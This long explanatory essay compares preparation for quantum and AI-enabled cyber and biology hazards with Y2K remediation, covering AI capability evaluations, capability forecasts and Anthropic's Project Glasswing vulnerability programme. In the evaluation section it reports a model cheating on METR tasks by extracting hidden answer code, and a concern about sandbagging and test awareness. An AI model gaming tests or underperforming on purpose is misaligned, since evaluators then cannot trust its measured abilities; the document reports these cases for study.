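Some preparations are useful even if the hazard comes much later than expected or not at all. OMB recommends cryptographic agility, which means designing systems so that the encryption method can be changed with little disruption. One way is to name the method in a configuration file instead of fixing it in the program. OMB notes that agility would also help if researchers found any other flaw in a method. An inventory of the encryption an organisation uses also has everyday uses, because it can help the organisation find outdated software and weak settings.

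A benefit of this kind lowers the probability at which preparation becomes worthwhile. Suppose an inventory costs £100,000 and could prevent a £1 million loss from a quantum attack. If it has no other use, it pays for itself only if the chance of preventing that loss is at least 10 per cent. If it also saves £80,000 in ordinary maintenance, its net cost falls to £20,000 and a 2 per cent chance is enough. The figures are invented, but they show how people who disagree widely about the date can agree on the same first step.

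Timing can also reduce the cost. OMB tells agencies to include post-quantum encryption in replacements they have already planned. This adds little to the price of a new server, whereas replacing a working server early means paying for one the agency didn't yet need.

Agility also protects against the risk of moving too soon. In 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. An organisation that had built SIKE permanently into its equipment would have had to start again. A hybrid system, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker must break both, gives some protection if the new method fails. But it needs more computing power, and OMB calls it an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

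The main objection is that the money and staff have other uses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio said the more immediate challenge was protecting the people and systems behind quantum research today. Thieves "do not need a quantum computer to steal quantum breakthroughs", he said, because ordinary access is enough. Illumio sells protection against ordinary attacks, but his point is sound. An agency with unpatched servers and few security specialists may do more harm than good if it moves those specialists to a threat that could be 15 years away. Many agencies similarly postponed computer security work before 2000 to finish their Y2K repairs.

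The White House estimates that migrating priority federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion. According to MeriTalk, a significant part of this would replace old systems that cannot run the new encryption. Agencies would have to replace many of these eventually, so the quantum threat, like Y2K, accounts for only part of the spending attributed to it. The shortage of specialists is harder to discount, because the 18 agencies that lacked expertise in 2025 cannot assign the same few people to two jobs at once.

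The objection is therefore weak against inventories and flexible design, which also help with today's attacks, but strong against replacing every vulnerable system early. It has some force against replacing the encryption on long-lived secrets now, because doing so may bring little everyday benefit, but a delay exposes data that no later repair can make secret again. An agency short of staff could reasonably start with those secrets and leave a public website with no confidential data until its next planned upgrade.

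The same test favours some defences against AI-assisted attacks. Dash's advice to disconnect devices that do not need to be online would also stop ordinary data thieves, and a hospital that practises working on paper is better prepared for a power cut or a failed software update. These everyday benefits make such measures easy to defend in a budget meeting. Advocates of a defence that is useful only against a hazard nobody has yet seen have to persuade the board with an estimate of how likely that hazard is, as the quantum planners do.

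## Warnings from AI capability tests compared with a calendar date

Estimates of Q-Day, when a quantum computer could break widely used encryption, rest on forecasts because no such machine exists to test. But developers or a government institute can test a new AI model before its release. Planners would like to use the results as a warning of AI hazards, as they used the calendar date for Y2K.

### What a capability test measures

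Most capability tests give a model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, turns such counts into a length of time, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

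If the curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose *H* is two hours and *b* is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance at a half-hour task, 50 per cent at a two-hour task and 20 per cent at an eight-hour task.

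The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish much faster than people. The horizon also doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

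The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to hacking, using tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

A company that ran a clock-forward test learned which of its own systems needed repair. A hospital manager who reads that a model has a horizon of 16 minutes cannot tell from that figure which of the hospital's systems criminals could break into, or when they will have a model as good. The figure measures how well a tool that an attacker might use performs on tasks that somebody else chose.

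AISI acknowledges both gaps. Even its more realistic tests, called cyber ranges, use small, undefended simulations of company networks, and the attack starts with the intruder already inside.

### Scores that are too low or too high

A model may do badly in a test because the testers equipped it poorly. AISI allows each attempt only 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare old and new models. It also uses a simple scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. AISI says both choices lead it to underestimate what models can do. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks every time under the token limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens. An attacker with enough money could pay for more, and AISI thinks this would probably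 improve results.

A test score can also go out of date when a model is updated but keeps its name. AISI first tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. No model had solved a range called "Cooling Tower" before the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Some models have no published score. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't have the staff to cover every release. Its page lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time-horizon score.

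Cheating can push scores in the other direction. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

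| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. According to AISI, METR's horizons for software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a 24-fold rise takes about 19 months, so the scoring rule alone can shift a model's position on the trend by that much.

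METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable judgement, but if testers use the trend to interpret a result, they cannot also use that result as independent evidence that the trend continues.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He worries that slightly lower scores on some biology tests could reflect "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, though he admits that this is a general worry more than a conclusion from those scores. Y2K testers did not have this problem, because a payroll program made the same calculation whether the year was 2000 or somebody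 had set the clock forward.

### Tests that became too easy

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The new set was adequate for about three months. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model's horizon is at least 16 hours and that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. With so few tasks, one unexpected success or failure can change the estimate a lot.

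AISI reached the same limit. The longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI therefore couldn't tell how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail. A test at its ceiling still gives a lower bound on a model's ability. But if the dangerous level lies beyond the longest task, a model could reach it without anyone noticing.

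The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but this is slow because timing a person on a week-long task takes a week. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates for the others. It has few human timings for the six longest tasks.

In November METR published a new round of evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none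 of the designs useful.

### From a test result to actual harm

A model that does well in tests may still be of little help to someone who wants to cause harm. The best evidence comes from biology, where leading models have outperformed experts on written tests and many people fear that they could guide a beginner through producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that examined this fear with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together imitated producing a virus from a known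 genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about 76 per cent of the time (P = 0.759).

Other measures favoured the AI group. At growing cells, 68.8 per cent of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

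Part of the explanation may be that beginners could not get as much from the models as experts can. For one task, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial doesn't show that AI is harmless in this field. The researchers had assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. But so few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

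The UK government summarises AISI's work in more alarming terms, saying that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory tasks "that would previously have been out of reach". The trial shows why such claims need a control group. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task the designers had expected them to find difficult. If everyone had used AI, the researchers might have credited the models with all the successes.

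Software work shows a similar gap between tests and use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview had already succeeded at about half of 16-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. The technology writer Naam uses similar company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. METR partly agrees, describing its own tasks as much "cleaner" than most jobs. But OpenAI's figures were only 23 and 13 per cent in March, so performance in real work is also rising quickly.

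An attacker may also need less reliability from a model than an employer does. Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" in about 30 per cent of attempts. A model with a 30 per cent chance of breaking into a network at each attempt would have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. However, a company that defends its network might notice the first failure and block the rest, which could not happen on AISI's undefended ranges.

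### Whether a trend can supply a date

If a capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, a planner can calculate the date when it will reach a given level. With a doubling time *d*, a *k*-fold rise takes *d* × log₂*k*, so an eightfold rise takes three doubling times.

The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, a rate its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives for some areas. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. If models could do one-hour tasks in February 2026, they would reach eight-hour tasks 24 months later, in February 2028, at the first rate and about 14 months later, in April 2027, at the second.

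The firm Lyptus Research made separate estimates for hacking tasks with help from ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares the time each rate implies.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Eightfold rise | 64-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 29 months | 59 months |
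| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 13 months | 25 months |

AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that changes the date of an eightfold rise by less than three months. But by May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both of AISI's estimates, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

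METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. However, the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so past results are little help in predicting when growth might level off.

Growth could also speed up if AI helps to build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect using the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, but called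 that number highly uncertain.

If hacking ability accelerated by the same factor, an eightfold rise that would have taken 24 months would take about 12, or between 8 and 18 across METR's range. The finding is open to doubt because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and because growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot judge these points well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

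Predicting a date also requires a threshold, and nobody knows at what time horizon a model could, for example, shut down a hospital's network. If one expert puts the threshold at 10 hours and another at 40, they disagree by two doublings, which is about 9 months at AISI's faster rate and 16 months at its slower one. Y2K planners didn't have this disagreement because they knew the date in advance.

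A rough date can still settle some decisions. If a dangerous ability is an eightfold rise away, a defence that takes six months will be ready in time at either of AISI's rates, and one that takes three years will be late at both. The choice between the rates matters only for defences that take between 14 and 24 months. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* applies the same uncertainty to planning, and describes a plan as bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

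### Results that arrive before the harm

Despite these faults, a test can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of abilities it had found in the model. Without such testing, the public might have learned of them from a wave of attacks. A calendar date could not have served as this warning, because nobody could have known in advance that April 2026 would matter.

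A company can also decide beforehand what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability level. OpenAI's policy defines levels called "High" and "Critical". The company announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far. Such thresholds partly substitute for a deadline, because managers don't have to debate from scratch each time whether to act.

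The company that judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also sells the model, and no scheduled event like the date rollover in 2000 will expose a mistaken judgement. METR provides an outside check, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

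### The adaptation buffer

Anthropic could restrict its own model, but it couldn't stop others from building one like it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before widely available models catch up with the best ones. Defenders then know what attackers will soon be able to do and have limited time to prepare.

Toner bases her argument on falling costs. The first model to reach a given level of ability may be extremely expensive, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. She estimates that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Models that anyone can download match the best private ones after months or years.

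For this reason, she thinks governments cannot keep a dangerous ability out of circulation indefinitely. They would have to monitor more and more people as the necessary hardware became more common. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land would come under suspicion because soil contains traces of it.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays the spread of a capability, and testers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Suppose open models catch up 18 months after the first capable model appears. Defenders have 24 months to prepare if tests give a clear forecast six months before that first model, but only 18 if the forecast comes when the model does.

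Toner thought it was already possible to forecast clearly that AI would help novices create known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun. Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave novices little help with the complete procedure. The two views are compatible, because the buffer is supposed to start before the ability is widespread. But the timing is awkward for a health ministry, which would have to pay for protective equipment and disease monitoring while the best available trial found no significant effect.

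Nobody knows when a buffer will end. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or that infrastructure operators might change too slowly. She also limits the idea to misuse by people. A model that acted against its developer's intentions could be dangerous on the developer's own computers, before anyone else had a copy. She is much less confident that adaptation would help in that case.

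### Acting on incomplete evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting choice for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that prove ineffective if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm evidence. Y2K managers faced a similar choice, but they knew the date by which they had to act.

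Better evidence also takes longer to collect. The biology trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost eight months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still in the laboratory. Over eight months, an ability that doubled every 4.7 months would more than triple. METR can finish a time-horizon evaluation in a few weeks, but its results show much less about what a person could do with the model. A government that waits for a trial as careful as Hong's before acting will therefore be judging models that newer ones have overtaken.

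Quick tests could become more informative for defenders. AISI is building new cyber ranges and plans to add active defences, so that a model has to get past the kind of protection a real organisation might have. If AISI published which defences stopped a model and which failed, a hospital could compare them with its own. The hospital would then have something closer to the list of faults that Y2K teams got by setting clocks forward, but it still wouldn't have a known date to prepare for.

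## Repairing software while attackers search for the same flaws

Of the work on AI hazards, the effort to repair software in 2026 most closely resembles Y2K remediation. Both involve faults in old programs with many owners, and too few people who can fix them. Some of the programs may even be the same. *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US government still relies on decades-old COBOL systems to collect taxes and pay Social Security. This time AI models are finding the faults, and attackers can use similar models to look for them.

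### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use its Mythos Preview model before other companies built similar ones. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company added about 150 organisations, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors, across more than 15 countries.

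One early discovery was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

The partners mostly searched their own systems. By July they had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), though this figure doesn't show how many were repaired. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is hard to judge because the partners who answered may have been those with the most to report.

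Repairs are easier to see in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in such software and of what happened to those flaws. The table compares Anthropic's figures for 22 May and 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
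| Judged to be real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

ITPro's *Cybersecurity in the age of Mythos* misreports one of the May figures. People had triaged about 1,900 of all 23,019 candidates, but the article says that those 1,900 came from the 6,202 that the model had rated high or critical. The progress report that Anthropic published on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 of these to be real, but only 1,094 to be high or critical. The model therefore seldom reported a flaw that did not exist, but it often overrated a flaw's severity.

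Maintainers are learning of flaws much faster than they can repair them. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532 more, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace of about three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no new ones. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

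The four-year estimate is rough. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of them will be wrong, and it may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and even a lead time of two years would exceed that warning time.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) checked them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws in its summary but listed 202 in its detailed ledger. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated for severity, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

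The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while it withheld details of the flaws it had found (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that anyone can check later that the details have not changed. This only partly answers the objection, because people cannot tell from the fingerprint in the meantime whether the flaw is serious.

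### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

Glasswing accounts for few of the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. A disclosed vulnerability normally receives a number in a catalogue called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of them, or about 0.5 per cent. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI explains most of the increase, because many researchers and companies besides Anthropic now use it to search code.

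The number of CVE entries has risen faster than forecast. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that in June FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 entries for the year. Part of the total comes from some organisations adding old records. Epoch AI (2026) warns that reporting habits differ widely, citing Linux, which began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes in 2024.

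*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release for July, a record at the time, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update (Carrier Management, 2026). Microsoft later surpassed its July record, fixing more than a thousand flaws in November and even more in October, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

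Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, so FIRST argued in June that the amount of urgent work would stay about the same. Figures for the first half of the year supported this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI (1.3 per cent), about the same share as for other flaws.

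VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws has grown faster since July 2026. VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws in the first half of the year, or about 80 a month. Clubic puts the year's total at 1,363 by mid-November, which works out to nearly 200 a month since July. The share of flaws that are exploited has stayed near 1.4 per cent, but the total number of flaws is much larger. Some of the additions may be older flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use, but security teams have to patch those too.

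### The outages of 12 to 17 November

The organisations whose systems failed in November gave various causes. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages*, Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* and Financial Express' *America’s week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours*.

| Organisation | Date | Reported cause | Change or test involved |
|---|---|---|---|
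| Microsoft | 12–14 November | An old software defect, rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity | A recent network change exposed a problem from an earlier upgrade |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A flood of data from two sites | A contractor had installed a new router |
| Workday (personnel software) | 13–14 November | The backup site connected to live databases | A test of the backup site |
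| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug in hardware on its own premises | None mentioned |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update | The update |
| NSA | 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | The maintenance |

Most of these failures followed deliberate work by staff or contractors, but the NSA's was the only one that a named official, the director of national intelligence, blamed on security patches. The FAA's contractor was installing a router, and Microsoft had been adding capacity. Apple's update may or may not have contained security patches. Workday's failure came from a safety exercise, as did the breakdown of Charlotte's emergency telephones during a Y2K test in December 1999.

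On 22 November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) went further in *Behind the Curtain*, writing that most of the malfunctions "appear to have resulted" from attempts to secure systems against future attacks. They had spoken to more than 50 leaders in government and business but offer no technical evidence for this. Lee, writing two days earlier, thought the outages were separate failures. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that organisations now have to install patches immediately, which would "create instability". This general prediction does not explain his own company's outage.

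Once Microsoft's email had failed, reporters looked for other failures, and Protos' *LIVE* (2026) included a National Weather Service website that was down for about an hour. That search may help explain the number of reported failures, which Senator Josh Hawley doubted could be a coincidence. Changes also cause outages in ordinary years, so a list of outages that followed changes is weak evidence of a rush to patch. Better evidence would be the number of security patches each organisation installed that month, compared with a normal month, and the share that caused a failure. Microsoft has promised a fuller report, which may settle whether rushed patching caused its own failure.

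### No test for completion

Y2K teams were looking for one kind of fault. BSI's four rules defined what a sound system had to do, and teams could test a system by setting its clock forward. A security vulnerability can be almost any mistake that lets an outsider do something the designer did not intend, so a search that finds nothing may mean that the program is sound or that the searcher lacked the skill to find the flaw.

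Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. It is very unlikely that the browser became ten times worse in two versions. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but the earlier search had clearly missed many vulnerabilities.

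Biologists have a method for estimating the number of fish in a lake that could, in principle, show how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds *a* flaws in a program, a second team independently finds *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists. The second team has found a share *m*/*a* of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, their total number is

*N* = *ab*/*m*.

If two teams find 200 and 150 flaws, with 50 in common, the estimated total is 600. Together they have found 300 different flaws, so an estimated 300 remain undiscovered.

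Two AI models are unlikely to search independently. If both find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, their lists overlap heavily, and an estimate of the remaining flaws based on that overlap is too low. Anthropic says that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws. This could mean that few are left, or only that more people are using similar models. A Y2K team that had tested a program thoroughly did not have to wonder whether next year's tools would find two-digit years that this year's had missed.

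### Patches that help attackers

Nobody was exploiting the Y2K flaw, so a company that published a repair in 1998 helped everyone else with the same product and risked, at worst, a lawsuit. A patch for a security vulnerability also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI models make this comparison faster, and once attackers have made it, every organisation that has not installed the patch is in more danger than before its release.

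The same problem affects how much defenders can tell each other. Anthropic at first required Glasswing partners to keep their findings inside the programme. In May it allowed them to share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and others, provided they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure (Quartz (2026)). Y2K companies also withheld their test results, but a law could remove much of their reason for doing so, whereas no law can stop attackers from reading a public report of a flaw.

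Attackers can try to exploit a flaw within hours of its publication. VulnCheck disclosed 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a controller that runs supermarket refrigeration. According to Clubic, VulnCheck's decoy devices recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in a US government database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the controller in March, so owners can only keep it off the internet and plan to replace it. Some owners of old equipment got past the Y2K rollover by setting the clock back to 1972, but there is no similar trick for stopping an attacker.

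Researchers who find a flaw normally give the software's maker 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. They are now shortening this period because somebody else may find the flaw first. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Google's Project Zero team will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with more flexible terms for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

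These deadlines have more force than a government's target year for new encryption because the details of a flaw become public when the period ends. The danger to users rises at once, and a company that is late cannot pretend that nothing has happened. But a deadline does not provide more people to do the repairs. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that open-source maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic has just granted 30 more days for serious flaws that had passed the existing 90-day limit. If maintainers cannot repair a flaw in 90 days, a 30-day limit may only give attackers the details sooner.

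Haste also produces bad repairs. In 1999 a faulty Y2K repair reportedly cut off American intelligence satellite data at the rollover. An adversary makes the choice between speed and testing much harder. Suppose a hospital can install a patch today or test it for a week first, and an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a system, which would cost £500,000. If testing reduces that chance to 0.5 per cent, it saves £7,500 on average.

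Whether a week of testing is worthwhile then depends on how likely attackers are to use the flaw that week. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack that does £5 million of damage, waiting costs £5,000 on average and the hospital should test. If attackers already have a working method and the chance is 1 per cent, waiting costs £50,000 on average and the hospital should install the patch at once. For most systems in 1998, an extra week of testing carried almost no such risk, because the fault could not cause damage until the date arrived.

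Since attackers exploit so few flaws, the low-risk case is probably more common. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines. According to Clubic, it now tells organisations to start with the flaws attackers are already using and with machines reachable from the internet. A hospital that follows this advice can still test most of its patches properly.

### Faster repairs and safer code

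Optimists reply that AI also speeds up repair, just as automated tools cut the cost of Y2K work in the 1990s. So far, the evidence is strongest for companies that repair their own code. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

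After a correction is written, somebody has to test it, and it protects each affected machine only once the owner installs it. AI that speeds up programming will therefore speed up the whole repair by less, unless it can also take over much of the testing.

Rewriting old programs in memory-safe languages could remove whole classes of flaw. In older languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data, or keep using memory it has already released. An attacker can often exploit either mistake to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages prevent nearly all such errors. By a rough count, two-thirds of the CVE records that Anthropic had made public by 2 November were for memory errors. The proportion may be lower elsewhere, since automated searches can confirm memory errors comparatively easily.

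Rewriting a program in another language would not remove errors of logic. One of the worst flaws on Anthropic's list let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, because the wolfSSL encryption library did not check them properly. Programmers can make that mistake in any language. A rewrite also carries the risks of the 1990s replacement projects. AI could make it much cheaper, but the owner would still have to show that the new program does everything people relied on the old one to do.

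Optimists also hope that the supply of old flaws will run out. In March, in a comment on the Linux news site LWN titled *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) agreed with another reader's suggestion that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers wrote new ones. Hendrix and Faler cite a November report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. But Joe Levy, who runs the security firm Sophos, expects the worldwide total for 2027 to exceed that of 2026. Torvalds and Levy could both be right, because Linux has far more capable maintainers than most software.

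New code may refill the backlog of flaws. People now use AI to write small, single-task programs, and Help Net Security notes that these often contain flaws that no public catalogue records. The same models can check code before anyone uses it, and some Glasswing partners already use them this way. The hopeful view is therefore most plausible for software whose owner checks every change and can deliver patches automatically, and least plausible for equipment that nobody maintains any more, like the supermarket controller.

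### Hazards that no patch can remove

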